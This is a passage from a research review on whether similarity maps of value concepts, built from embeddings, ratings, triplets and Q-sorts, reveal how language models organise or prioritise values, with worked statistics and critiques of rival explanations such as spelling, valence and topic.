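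Some of the success behind the 79% figure is due to leadership theory and not the wording of the questions. The algorithms treated "It is raining" and "It is not raining" as very similar, so they could not tell which questions would correlate negatively. The researchers used the theory to supply the negative signs, and correctly anticipated 255 of the 264 negative correlations in the first survey.

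The method also failed on a personality test that 5,332 students took, where it explained only 0.4% of the variance. The researchers had expected this, because some test designers deliberately avoid questions that repeat one another. Better algorithms might explain more, but the result shows that wording doesn't explain the answers to every questionnaire equally well. Arnulf and colleagues did not test Schwartz's questionnaire, so their figures can't be applied to it.

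*Semantic algorithms can detect how media language shapes survey responses* assumes that people's survey answers depend on their semantic habits. A language model learns such habits from vast amounts of text. If these habits produce much of the pattern in human answers, a model could reproduce the pattern without having any of the motives researchers usually infer from it.

### The circle in embeddings

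Pellert and colleagues found much of the circle in text embeddings, using a method they call SQuID ("Survey and Questionnaire Item Embeddings Differentials"). Their 57 items come from a standard questionnaire based on Schwartz's theory, with three items for each of the 19 narrower values. A typical item is "It is important to him to have a good time". They embedded the male and female versions of each item and averaged the two vectors. They then centred the vectors, averaged the three items for each value, and correlated every pair of values.

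Centring produces the negative correlations by removing what all the sentences have in common. Items about thinking for oneself and items about following rules differ from the average in roughly opposite ways, so their correlation can be negative.

The embedding scores have a correlation of 0.74 with the human ones, so a straight-line prediction from the embeddings explains 55% (0.74 squared) of the variance in the human correlations. The researchers suggest several possible sources for the other 45%, including noise in people's answers, biases in the embedding models' training text, and real differences between what embeddings and self-ratings capture.

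The result comes from the best of five embedding models. Its map had similarities of 0.88 and 0.82 with the human map on the two axes, while the map from a model trained on personality questionnaires had only 0.53 and 0.26. So embedding the questionnaire and subtracting the average doesn't always produce the circle.

The questionnaire is freely available online, so the models may have learned from it or from papers about it. Pellert and colleagues doubt that this matters much, partly because they never told the models what the vectors were for. But it is hard to be sure, because text that discusses power and achievement together could bring their vectors closer without any hint about the test's purpose.

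This result matters for the priority reading because an embedding model has no priorities to reveal. It gives no advice and never has to choose between helping a friend and getting a promotion, yet much of the circle appears. Researchers have also reported traces of the circle in the activations of models that do give advice, but the embedding result shows that a system doesn't need priorities of its own to produce much of it.

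### The circle in models' answers

Rozen and colleagues looked for the circle in a different kind of data, questionnaire answers. They asked six models that are now several generations old, including GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, to answer the same 57-item questionnaire by rating how much each person described was like them. Each model answered the whole questionnaire in one session and repeated this 300 times for each style of prompt, with each session standing in for a person. The researchers correlated the values across sessions, mapped them with MDS and compared the result with the human map, using a measure of misfit that is 0 for a perfect match.

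With the questionnaire's ordinary instructions, the models failed to produce the human circle, with misfit ranging from 0.42 to 0.92. This is partly because correlations require variation, and a model that answers the same prompt 300 times may hardly vary. In one condition, a model gave some values the same score every time, so the researchers could not calculate the correlations. But the models also gave inconsistent answers to different items about the same value, which a lack of variation wouldn't explain.

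The circle appeared reliably when the researchers added a "Value Anchor", an instruction to answer as a person with one particular value, such as "being ambitious and successful". The misfit then fell to between 0.10 and 0.23 for every model. Prompts that supplied a name, a short invented biography or demographic details gave mixed results, with misfits from 0.12 to 0.75.

The anchor works because the models fill in the rest of the character's values. They give the highest scores to the value in the prompt, fairly high scores to its neighbours on the circle, and lower scores to more distant values. Pakizeh and colleagues worried that people might do something similar, settling on one value and deriving the others from it, but here the researcher supplies the first value.

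The anchored circle therefore combines sessions in which the models answer as people with opposite priorities, such as someone who wants authority over others and someone who wants to care for family and friends. The contrast between these sessions produces the circle. This is good evidence that the models can work out which priorities tend to go together in people, but it would be strange to treat the circle as a record of the models' own priorities, because the prompts supplied a different priority each time.

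Rozen and colleagues rightly analyse the ranking of values separately, using average scores instead of correlations. A model can rank values much as humans do even when the relations among its values differ from the human pattern. When Gemini 1.0 Pro answered under a series of invented names at temperature zero, its published ranks had a correlation of 0.84 with the human ranking, but its misfit to the human circle was 0.71.

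With the ordinary instructions, GPT-4 ranked conformity to rules first of the 19 values, whereas people rank it 16th. It ranked caring for people close to oneself 18th, whereas people rank that first. These rankings show GPT-4's stated priorities, which no similarity matrix could show. Because the priorities are only stated and may change with the prompt, it is uncertain whether they reflect anything about how GPT-4 behaves.

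### What does a recovered circle support?

A circle recovered from a model's similarity judgments is evidence of how the model organises values, but only in the task that produced it. People's maps changed considerably when they sorted values into piles instead of rating them, so a model may not use the same arrangement in every task either.

The evidence best supports the knowledge reading. A match like the one Pellert and colleagues found shows that embeddings contain accurate information about how human priorities vary together. If the semantic account is right, much of this information could be knowledge of what words mean. The anchored answers are better evidence of knowledge about people, because the models used one stated priority to predict a set of others. Some of that success could still come from recalling Schwartz's theory.

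The circle alone is no evidence for the priority reading. It is compatible with every ranking of the values, and it can appear in a system that never chooses between values and in a model playing characters with opposite aims.

People who think that meaning and motivation are linked can cite the main experiments by Pakizeh and colleagues as their best evidence. In the first, 44 students rated the importance of two values in turn. They rated the second value faster when its motive was similar or opposed to the first value's motive than when the motives were unrelated. In another experiment, 52 other students chose which of two values mattered more to them, and they took longest when the motives were similar. The researchers then repeated the first experiment with the 48 students who also judged relatedness in meaning. The values' positions on the circle still affected rating speed after the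 researchers controlled for those judgments.

So in people, the circle seems to reflect more than the meanings of words. A defender of concept maps could add that values are concepts of goals, and that understanding why power and benevolence conflict involves understanding what pursuing each would be like. On this view, a map can limit which rankings of values are plausible, although it can't give the ranking itself. For example, someone who ranks benevolence first will probably rank universalism high and power low.

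This idea can be made precise. Suppose the weight that a person or model gives to a value follows a smooth wave around the circle:

w = m + a cos(θ − φ)

Here w is the weight of a value, θ is its angle on the circle, m is the average weight, a is positive and sets how much the weights differ, and φ is the angle where they are highest. Suppose the ten values are 36 degrees apart, m = 5, a = 3, and the peak is at benevolence. Then benevolence gets 8, universalism 7.4, power 2.6 and achievement 2. A map gives the angles, so a researcher who also knows where the peak is can work out the whole ranking.

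But the map doesn't show φ. If the peak moves to the opposite side of the circle, benevolence gets 2, universalism 2.6, power 7.4 and achievement 8, while every angle between values stays the same. This is nearly the same contrast as between models X and Y. The reply therefore shows that the map is useful, but only when combined with another measurement of what the model puts first.

Its usefulness would depend on how closely real priorities follow the wave. In five of the six models that Rozen and colleagues tested, the anchored answers roughly followed it. However, those priorities belonged to assigned characters, and human averages depart from the wave in important places, such as the large gap between achievement and dominance. To test the map on a model's own priorities, a researcher could observe the model's choices between a few pairs of conflicting values, use the map to predict its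 choices for the other pairs, and check whether the predictions were more accurate than those based on the average human ranking. Evidence that training a model towards one value shifts neighbouring values on the map would also support the defender's case.

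## What else can make two value concepts look similar?

Two value words can get a high similarity score because their meanings are related, because they concern the same topic, because they are spelled similarly or because both have pleasant associations. A concept map doesn't show which of these causes produced the score. Both the organisation reading and the knowledge reading depend on ruling out the last three.

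### Similar in what respect?

The philosopher Nelson Goodman thought that similarity was too vague to explain anything, because we learn almost nothing from "A is similar to B" until somebody adds in what respect. *Respects for Similarity* (Medin, Goldstone and Gentner, 1993) quotes his 1972 essay, in which he called similarity "a pretender, an imposter, a quack". At an airport, a bystander may group the bags by shape and colour, the pilot by weight, and the passengers by owner.

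Counting shared properties doesn't solve the problem. If any group of things can count as a property, then any two of n things share 2ⁿ⁻² groups, because each of the other n − 2 things can be either in or out. On Schwartz's list of 57 values, loyalty and obedience share 2⁵⁵ groups, or about 36 quadrillion, and loyalty and wealth share the same number. Somebody has to decide which properties matter, and for Goodman, similarity depends entirely on that decision.

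People's similarity judgments depend on how a researcher asks. In *Features of Similarity* (Tversky, 1977), 66 of 69 students preferred the phrase "North Korea is similar to Red China" to the reverse. Two other groups of 77 rated the similarity of 21 pairs of countries on a 20-point scale, with the countries in each pair reversed for the second group. Ratings were higher on average when the less prominent country came first.

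His explanation, the contrast model, treats each item as a set of features:

S(a, b) = θf(A ∩ B) − αf(A − B) − βf(B − A)

The first term covers the features that a and b share, the second covers those that only a has, and the third covers those that only b has. The function f measures how prominent a set of features is, and θ, α and β are weights. If α is larger than β, features that only the first-named item has lower the similarity more than features that only the second has. Suppose the shared features have a prominence of 5, the features that only North Korea has a prominence of 2, and the features that only China has a prominence of 6, with θ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25. The similarity of North Korea to China is then 5 − 1 − 1.5 = 2.5, but the similarity of China to North Korea is 5 − 3 − 0.5 = 1.5.

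The effect of order is usually modest. When Medin and colleagues reversed the order of 17 pairs, such as doctors and engineers, the average rating of a pair changed by about one point out of 20. Still, averaging the two orders hides any asymmetry, and cosine similarity can't show it because it is the same in both directions. Ku and colleagues note that Tversky's criticisms are directly relevant to systems that represent information as vectors.

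Context can matter much more. Tversky asked people which of three countries was most similar to Austria. When the choices were Sweden, Hungary and Poland, 49% chose Sweden and 36% chose Hungary. When Norway replaced Poland, only 14% chose Sweden and 60% chose Hungary. People probably thought about political systems when Poland was on the list (this was during the Cold War) and about geography when Norway was. Similarity ratings of neighbouring countries also rose when the list covered two continents instead of one. A researcher can avoid that last effect with a model by asking about each pair in a separate conversation, but a triplet task always includes other concepts as context.

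### Does the comparison itself settle the respect?

Medin and colleagues argue that people don't fill in the missing respect at random, because the two things in a comparison limit each other. Goodman's objection would be fatal if the choice were random. Goodman had called similarity a chameleon, and they reply that it is more like "two yoked chameleons", which may be more orderly than one.

In one of their experiments, 24 students compared ambiguous drawings with clearer ones, describing what the two drawings in each pair shared and how they differed. One ambiguous drawing could be seen as having three or four prongs. Students tended to find three prongs when they compared it with a three-pronged drawing and four when they compared it with a four-pronged one. On average, 15.75 descriptions of each ambiguous drawing fitted the version suggested by the clearer drawing, and 4.86 fitted the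 other version.

The same thing seems to happen with words. When Medin and colleagues informally asked people to describe candy bars, nobody mentioned that cinemas sell them, but this was by far the most common answer when people compared candy bars with popcorn.

This is a good reply to Goodman, but it creates a problem for concept maps. If each pair of concepts determines the respect in which it is compared, the scores in a similarity matrix may not all measure the same thing. In an example Tversky borrows from William James, Jamaica is similar to Cuba because they are close together, and Cuba was similar to Russia in its politics, but Jamaica and Russia are not similar at all. No concept map can show this accurately, because placing Cuba near both Jamaica and Russia puts those two fairly near each other. Likewise, loyalty might resemble obedience because both can involve deferring to someone,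 and resemble love because both involve attachment, though obedience and love have little in common.

Similarity judgments can even be circular, which no arrangement of points can reproduce. In *Similarity in context*, Goldstone, Medin and Halberstadt (1997) found cases in which people judged a target more similar to A than to B, more similar to B than to C, and more similar to C than to A.

### Numbers that look alike

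Language models also mix different kinds of similarity in their ratings. For example, 200 is very close to 199 in size, but as a string of digits it looks more like 100. Marjieh and colleagues measured this mixture in six models' ratings of whole numbers up to 999, using a prompt that didn't mention either kind of similarity.

The researchers built a matrix for each possible cause. The first used Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of characters that someone must insert, delete or replace to turn one string into another. It is 1 for 200 and 100, and 3 for 200 and 199. The second used the difference between the numbers' logarithms, because people notice a gap of ten more easily between small numbers than between large ones. After converting both distances to similarities, the researchers fitted a regression:

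model's rating = a + b × (digit similarity) + c × (size similarity)

They also fitted each cause alone. Averaged over the six models, size and digits together explained 72.6% of the variance in the ratings, and size alone explained about 60.8%. Adding digits to size therefore explained another 11.8% of the variance.

The researchers then reduced the ambiguity by writing each number in programming notation, either as a whole number, such as int(200), or as a string of characters, such as str(200).

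| Prompt | Size and digits together | Size alone | Digits alone | Explained only by digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain number | 72.6% | 60.8% | 21.4% | 11.8% |
| int( ) | 72.2% | 64.6% | 15.7% | 7.6% |
| str( ) | 62.1% | 41.1% | 31.0% | 21.0% |

Asking for whole numbers cut the part of the similarity due only to digits by about a third. These models process each number up to 999 as a single unit, so the effect doesn't come simply from feeding them digits one at a time. They must have learned from text how the numbers are written.

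The appearance of numbers mattered more when the notation was unfamiliar. For Llama 3.1 70B, size alone explained 78% of the variance and digits alone explained 11% when the numbers were in base 10. In base 4, size alone explained 34% and digits alone explained 37%. Appearance might also matter more for uncommon value words such as "universalism", although the study tested only numbers.

The researchers also gave the models a practical choice. A chemist needs a concentration of 785 parts per million and has two test tubes, one at 685, which looks more like 785, and one at 791, which is closer in size. With three-digit numbers, Llama 3.1 8B picked the tube with the similar-looking number 37% of the time, Llama 3.1 70B 11% of the time, and GPT-4o almost never (0.02%). Yet digits alone explained 36% of the variance in GPT-4o's similarity ratings, over three times as much as in Llama 70B's. GPT-4o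 heavily mixed digits and size when rating similarity, but chose by size when the question made clear that size mattered.

### Can a researcher choose the respect?

In *Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) tested whether they could switch a model from one basis for judging similarity to another. They used 25 man-made objects and 21 fruits or vegetables, all roughly spherical. The two groups had similar ranges of size, so kind and size varied independently. Three fairly small open models answered 2,500 questions about which of two items was more similar to a third. The prompt specified similarity in kind, similarity in size, or just similarity.

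With the neutral prompt, the models' answers reflected kind more than size, much as pre-trained models in the study by Linhardt and colleagues matched "cat" with "rat". The researchers turned each set of answers into a map and compared it with maps from people who had judged kind or size. The table shows how well the maps matched, with 1 for a perfect match.

| Model | Human kind map, neutral prompt | Human kind map, "kind" prompt | Human size map, neutral prompt | Human size map, "size" prompt |
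|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.34 |

Studdiford and colleagues also tried steering, changing the model's activations directly while leaving the prompt neutral. In one version, they took the average difference between activations on contrasting sets of examples and used it to push the model towards size or kind. Prompting produced more correct answers than steering for both size and kind, but more human-like maps only for kind.

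Naming the respect in the prompt is the best and easiest of the methods tested, but it doesn't guarantee a human-like map. The low figures for size suggest that a model can often pick the item of the right size and still arrange all 46 items differently from people.

### A map that sorted sentences by concreteness

Even when a map has clear groups, they may not reflect the property the researcher had in mind. *Mapping 'Profundity' in LLMs*, a 2026 student project by Thomas, examined whether Llama 3 8B represents how profound a sentence is. The 600 sentences were quotations from well-known writers, grand-sounding nonsense from a template ("Our inner self reveals itself as the doorway to compassion"), and mundane remarks about things like houseplants.

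A three-dimensional map of the model's activations mostly separated the mundane sentences from the nonsense and the real quotations, which partly overlapped. The main axis may reflect how concrete the words were rather than how profound the sentences were. Positions on it had a correlation of 0.66 with published human ratings of concreteness, and the nonsense was about as abstract as the real quotations. Word frequency had almost no correlation with the axis (−0.01).

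Thomas had asked for mundane sentences that were concrete, which made this result likely. Concreteness might not dominate a better-matched list, but the project still shows how easily a researcher could give an axis the wrong name.

The map also left out a lot of information. A simple classifier using all 4,096 numbers in each activation vector sorted the sentences into the three types with 98% accuracy. The classifier may have relied on writing style, though, since the three types came from different sources.

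### Rival causes for value words

Most lists of values contain pairs that could score as highly similar for reasons other than a shared motive. The pairs below are illustrations, not experimental results.

| Rival cause | Example | Why the score might be high |
|---|---|---|
| Shared topic | Obedience and rebellion | Both concern authority |
| Word frequency | Love and power | Both are very common words |
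| Spelling | Loyalty and royalty | They differ by one letter |
| Co-occurrence | Liberty and equality | They often appear together, as in the French national motto |
| Concreteness | Wealth and cleanliness | Both are easier to picture than wisdom or inner harmony |
| Valence | Kindness and success | Both sound good |

Some of these causes are harder to separate from meaning than others. Spelling has little to do with what a value is, so any influence from it is an error. Co-occurrence is harder to separate from meaning because people often mention two values together when the values are related. Valence may be part of what a word means, since it would be odd to understand "cruelty" without knowing that it is bad.

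Centring the vectors, as SQuID does, doesn't remove what only some of the items share. If half the words on a list sound good and half sound bad, that difference remains after centring.

### Why opposites can look alike

Opposites are usually alike in most respects. Obedience and rebellion are both responses to someone in authority, and differ mainly in whether the person complies. Tversky's model can therefore score them as more similar than obedience and wealth. Suppose all features are equally prominent, shared features have a weight of θ = 1, and the features unique to each concept have weights of α = β = 0.5. If obedience and rebellion share four features and each has one of its own, their similarity is 4 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 3. If obedience and wealth share one feature and each has four of its own, their similarity is 1 − 2 − 2 = −3.

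Training on text can also make a model treat opposites as alike, because opposites fit into the same sentences. For example, either "obedience" or "rebellion" can follow "the king responded to their". The algorithms that Arnulf and colleagues used had the same weakness with negated sentences.

People rate opposites as more similar when a third word appears with them. Medin and colleagues had 63 students rate the similarity of word pairs from 1 to 9. Black and white scored 2.2 when they appeared alone, but 4.0 when students rated black against both white and red on the same screen. Across eight such sets, the average for opposites rose from 4.5 to 5.5, while the average for the other pairs rose only from 5.0 to 5.3. A third word draws attention away from the difference between opposites and toward what they share.

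This was an experiment on people, but it suggests a particular risk for triplet tasks. If the three words are obedience, rebellion and wealth, wealth is the obvious odd one out, and the scoring then counts obedience and rebellion as similar. With a list of 57 values, every pair appears in 55 triplets, and the third word will often be unrelated to both.

An ordinary rating scale from "completely different" to "extremely similar" has no separate place for opposites, so obedience and rebellion could get a low score because they are opposed, and obedience and wealth could get the same score because they are unrelated. Tversky found that one pair can be rated both more similar and more different than another. In one group, 67% said that West and East Germany were more similar to each other than Ceylon and Nepal were, while 70% of another group said that the two Germanys were more different.

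Schwartz's circle puts obedience and freedom on opposite sides because their motives conflict, but a map organised by topic might put them side by side. Anyone who took closeness on that map as a sign of shared priorities would expect a model that favours obedience to favour freedom too.

### Removing the rival causes

The first step is for the prompt to say in what respect the values should be compared. A researcher could ask how far pursuing loyalty helps or hinders pursuing obedience, instead of asking how similar the two are. The scale could run from −100 for values that defeat each other, through 0 for unrelated values, to 100 for values that always go together. A neutral prompt and one that asks about similarity of topic would be useful comparisons. If all three prompts produce the same map, the model probably isn't comparing the values in the respect the researcher named. If a prompt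 closely follows Schwartz's definitions, the model may simply recall his theory.

The next step is to match the items, as Studdiford and colleagues did by choosing man-made objects and plants of similar sizes. For a list of values, this means giving each higher-order group a similar mix of common and rare, concrete and abstract, and pleasant and unpleasant words. If all the conservation words are rare and all the openness words are common, no later calculation can reliably show whether the map was divided by value or by word frequency.

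A researcher can also choose items for which two causes predict different answers, as with the test tubes. For example, they could ask whether "obedience" is closer to "compliance" or to "disobedience". Similarity in meaning predicts "compliance", while similarity in spelling predicts "disobedience". Shared topic would not predict either answer, because all three words concern authority.

The last step is to partial out the causes that remain. The researcher makes a rival matrix, such as one that records how similar each pair of words is in valence, and calculates how well the model's matrix matches the human one once the rival has been taken into account. For a model's scores x, human scores y and a rival z, the partial correlation is

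r(xy·z) = (r(xy) − r(xz) r(yz)) / √((1 − r(xz)²)(1 − r(yz)²))

Here r(xy) is the ordinary correlation between x and y, and the other terms are defined the same way. The result is the correlation between the parts of x and y that a straight-line prediction from z does not explain.

In the earlier example with benevolence (B), universalism (U), power (P) and achievement (A), the rank correlation between the model and the people was 0.886. Suppose benevolence and universalism sound equally good, and power and achievement equally bad. Then those two pairs match in valence and the other four pairs don't. Tied pairs get the average of the ranks they would otherwise occupy.

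| Pair | Human rank | Model rank | Valence rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| BU | 6 | 6 | 5.5 |
| BP | 1 | 2 | 2.5 |
| BA | 4 | 3 | 2.5 |
| UP | 2 | 1 | 2.5 |
| UA | 3 | 4 | 2.5 |
| PA | 5 | 5 | 5.5 |

Valence has a correlation of 0.828 with both the human and the model ranks. Controlling for valence lowers the correlation between the human and model ranks from 0.89 to 0.64, calculated as (0.886 − 0.828²)/(1 − 0.828²). Four concepts are too few to show whether the remaining correlation is more than chance.

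The fall doesn't prove that valence caused the original match, because in this example all of Schwartz's self-transcendence words sound good and all of his self-enhancement words sound bad. Partialling out valence therefore also removes any real agreement about motives. The solution is a list that includes some self-enhancement words that sound good, such as "success", and some self-transcendence words that sound less appealing, such as "self-denial".

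The opposite error can occur if the valence scores are noisy, because the calculation then removes only part of valence's influence and the remaining correlation looks more meaningful than it is. If there are several rival explanations, the researcher can put them all into one regression, as Marjieh and colleagues did with digits and size, and see how much the human matrix adds to the prediction. Any significance test should still shuffle the concepts, not the individual pairs, because controlling for another explanation doesn't make the pairs independent.

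## Do different ways of asking give the same map?

If a concept map shows how a model organises values, a different method should produce much the same map. Suppose similarity ratings put loyalty close to obedience, but triplet judgments from the same model put them far apart. A researcher would then have no good reason to think either map shows how the model organises values.

People's maps of values also changed when they sorted words into piles instead of rating them. It is therefore fairer to test whether a model's maps agree with one another about as well as people's do than to require perfect agreement.

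### Tools and reptiles

*Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* reports an early version of this test, from 2023, with 15 tools and 15 reptiles or amphibians. Ten Americans rated every pair, and 18 Americans did a triplet task. The third task used lists of properties that Belgian students had written in Dutch for each item. Four raters had checked which properties applied to which items, and items with many properties in common counted as similar.

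GPT-3 did the same three tasks. The researchers made a three-dimensional map from each set of answers and calculated how much of the variation in one map's distances was explained by the distances in another.

| Maps compared | People | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Features and triplets | 96% | 72% |
| Features and ratings | 84% | Less than half |
| Triplets and ratings | 72% | Less than half |

The human maps agreed well with each other even though the tasks were in two languages and the participants lived in different countries. GPT-3's maps agreed less, and how closely they matched the human maps depended on the task. GPT-3's map explained 89% of the variation in the human map for the feature task, 80% for triplets, and only 51% for ratings.

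The paper's title slightly overstates the result, because GPT-3's feature and triplet maps agreed with each other as well as the human triplet and rating maps did. Most of the disagreement came from the ratings. This is a problem for anyone who maps values, since rating pairs is the simplest of the three tasks and needs the fewest resources.

Consistent answers within a task did not guarantee agreement between tasks. A map fitted to 90% of GPT-3's triplet answers correctly predicted 78% of the remaining 10%, slightly more than the 75% for people.

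The researchers suggest that people have a common core of concepts they use in every task. A language model computes its representation of each word from the surrounding text, so a new prompt may produce a new arrangement. This could still be true of current models, but the study's results are out of date. Another model in the study, FLAN-T5 XXL, couldn't separate tools from reptiles in its ratings, whereas Ogg and colleagues later found that GPT-4o's ratings of everyday words agreed well with people's.

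The choice of items also made agreement easy. Any two maps that separate tools from reptiles will match fairly well, even if they arrange the items within each group badly. Values don't fall into two obvious groups, so the human agreement figures would probably be lower for values.

### Newer comparisons

Linhardt and colleagues got two sets of answers to their word triplets, one by prompting the models and one by computing cosine similarities between the words' activations. The table shows how often the answers in each set matched the human majority for some of the instruction-tuned models.

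| Model | From activations | By prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 80% | 44% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 80% | 48% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81% | 69% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 79% | 79% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82% | 82% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 82% | 83% |

The two smallest models' prompted answers were about as accurate as guessing, which would be right about half the time, even though their activations contained the information needed for good answers. This gap disappeared in the larger models. Two methods can therefore disagree because a model is bad at one of the tasks, and a more capable model may not have this problem.

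However, equal scores don't show that the two methods produce the same map. If both match people on 82% of triplets but never make mistakes on the same triplet, they agree with each other on only 64%. If their mistakes are unrelated, they agree on about 70%. The activation scores are also slightly inflated because they come from the best-performing layer.

*From Associations to Activations* (Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) compared each model's answers in two tasks with its activations, using eight models and 5,000 nouns. In a forced-choice task, the model saw a noun and picked the two most closely related words from a list of 16. In a free-association task, it produced five related words. Two nouns counted as similar if they led to similar answers.

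Similarities from forced choice correlated with those from the activations at 0.43 on average, compared with 0.18 for free association. The gap between the two tasks was about 0.30 for abstract categories such as cognition and feeling, and about 0.13 for plants, animals and food. Most value words are abstract, so the choice of task may matter more for them than it did for tools and reptiles.

In free association, a model can answer with any word in its vocabulary, so two nouns rarely share many answers. Schiekiera and colleagues think this makes the similarity scores noisy. If so, a poor match between free association and another task could just mean that free association needs far more data, rather than that it reveals a different organisation of concepts.

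Even one set of answers can lead to two different conclusions. *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (Bollepally, Yamauchi and colleagues, 2026) uses ratings of 240 sentences by 211 students and several models. The sentences included idioms, jokes, sarcasm and slang, as well as altered versions that made little sense or lost the original effect. Each sentence came with 40 questions, such as whether it was sarcastic or concerning, answered on a scale from 1 to 10.

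The researchers compared the ratings directly, then used RSA to compare the distances between sentences. The table shows the correlations between each model and people, first with the instructions the students received and then with a stricter prompt that told the model to stay between 1 and 10 and justify its rating in one sentence.

| Model | Ratings, original prompt | Structure, original prompt | Ratings, stricter prompt | Structure, stricter prompt |
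|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.19 |

The ratings usually matched people better than the structure did. This can happen because small errors in ratings can produce large errors in distances. If people rate two remarks 8 out of 10 for sarcasm and a model rates them 7 and 9, each rating is off by only one point, but the distance between the remarks changes from zero to two.

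Part of the gap may also come from the analysis. Bollepally and colleagues averaged the ratings over all the sentences in a category before comparing them, which removes noise, but they calculated distances between individual sentences. The drop from 0.74 to 0.63 is therefore weak evidence that GPT-4 organises sentences differently from people.

Llama's results are more worrying for concept maps. The stricter prompt hardly changed how well its ratings matched people's, but the match in structure fell from 0.49 to 0.19, a drop that checking the ratings alone would not have revealed.

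Larger models didn't consistently do better either. Across three Gemma models with 9, 27 and 31 billion parameters, the match in structure for emotional sentences fell from 0.70 to 0.31. For slang, it rose from 0.43 in the 27-billion model to 0.69 in the 31-billion model. The three models belong to different generations, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

### Sorting 140 statements about values

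Unlike those studies, Zheng and colleagues used a list of values. In their study, 35 people from 22 countries sorted moral statements into nine columns, a method called a Q-sort. A typical statement is "Rules should apply equally to everyone, regardless of their social status." Twelve models each ranked all 140 statements ten times at temperature 0 and ten times at 0.7, which made 240 sorts.

The table gives the results at temperature 0. Repeatability is the average correlation between pairs of sorts by the same model. The next column gives a Procrustes score for how closely the model's map of the statements matches the human map, and the last column gives the rank correlation between the distances in the two maps.

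| Model | Repeatability | Match with human map | Correlation of distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.473 | 0.372 | 0.105 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.546 | 0.277 | 0.032 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.599 | 0.371 | 0.176 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.728 | 0.186 | 0.029 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.759 | 0.047 | −0.012 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.794 | 0.174 | 0.052 |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.803 | 0.237 | 0.122 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.863 | 0.139 | −0.040 |
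| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.997 | 0.065 | −0.033 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 1.000 | No map | No map |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.000 | No map | No map |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.000 | No map | No map |

Gemini 2.5 Pro gave almost the same ranking every time, but its map had almost nothing in common with the human one. Even unrelated maps tend to score slightly above zero after Procrustes fitting. GPT-5.1 was the least repeatable model, and its map matched the human one most closely, although its score of 0.372 is still low.

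GPT-5.1's ranking also depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. When Zheng and colleagues paraphrased the prompt, the average rankings from the two versions had a correlation of 0.10 at temperature 0 and 0.30 at temperature 0.7.

Some of this difference must be noise, because they ran each version only three times and GPT-5.1's sorts vary a lot anyway. The Spearman-Brown formula shows how much agreement to expect from noise alone. If single sorts correlate at r, the averages of k sorts should correlate at

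kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With r = 0.473 and k = 3, this gives 1.419/1.946, or about 0.73. The actual figures of 0.10 and 0.30 are far lower, so the new wording seems to have changed the ranking itself. The check covered only one model, and a model that gives more repeatable answers might also be less sensitive to wording.

### Differences between people and differences between runs

The researchers in the Q-sort study built the human and model maps from different kinds of variation. This makes the low match scores hard to interpret, so they aren't clear evidence that the models organise values differently from people.

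The human map comes from differences between people. Zheng and colleagues grouped participants with similar sorts and found three shared viewpoints, which they named Empathic Protection (22 people), Civic Decency (8) and Liberty & Accountability (5). A statement's scores in the three viewpoints are its coordinates on the map. A statement that all three groups rank high therefore lies far from one they all rank low.

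The model's map is based on differences between its own ten runs, so it shows the statements whose placement varied and loses the model's clearest priorities. The researchers analyzed the runs with principal component analysis, which normally begins by subtracting each statement's average score. Suppose a model puts "protect people from harm" in the top column every time and "compete and excel" in the bottom column every time. After the subtraction, both statements score zero in every run, so they land on the same spot in the middle of the map.

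A model could therefore share human values and still get a low score. If a model reproduced the Empathic Protection ranking except for a few random slips, its map would reflect only those slips and would hardly match the human map.

A model whose answers never vary has no map. This happened with both of the smaller Qwen models, and Zheng and colleagues rightly say that a missing score is neither high nor low. Gemini 3 Flash Preview had no map at temperature 0 but had one at 0.7, with a match of 0.124. Temperature is a setting for randomness, so changing it probably didn't give the model a value structure.

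The published figures fit this explanation. More repeatable models tended to match the human map less well, perhaps because their few variations were mostly noise. The rank correlation between repeatability and match with the human map is −0.75 across the nine models with a map at temperature 0, and −0.67 across the ten with a map at temperature 0.7. But nine or ten models from four families are too few to settle the matter.

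One comparison avoids the problem. Zheng and colleagues also correlated each model's average ranking with whichever of the three human viewpoints it matched best. The median correlation was 0.14 and the highest was 0.33, so the models' rankings do seem to differ from the human ones. But GPT-5.1's rankings under two wordings differed from each other about as much, so correlations this low aren't enough to show that a model's values differ from people's.

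Another limitation is that the statements cover Schwartz's 19 narrower values unevenly. Of the 140 statements, 42 are about justice and the welfare of all people, only one is about pleasure, and none is about excitement, humility or control over resources. A model and a person might get a low match because they rank different kinds of fairness differently, even if they agree that fairness matters more than wealth.

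A better-matched study could have each of the 35 people sort the statements ten times and compare variation within a person with variation within a model. It could also treat many different models as participants and look for viewpoints they share.

### Having a model answer as many people

Researchers can also vary the respondents by asking one model to answer as many different people. Fuentes-Jofre and Candia (2026) did this in *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive*. They used data from 1,991 adults in Chile, 843 in France and 434 in Brazil, each of whom had chosen between two policy proposals at least 20 times. For each choice, they gave a model the person's age, sex and position on a left-right scale, and asked it to choose on that person's behalf.

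Three models then repeated the task with the two proposals in reverse order. Between 12.3% and 31.2% of their choices changed, depending on the model, country and prompt. The temperature was zero, so random sampling doesn't explain the changes. A map built from choices in only one order would partly reflect which proposal came first.

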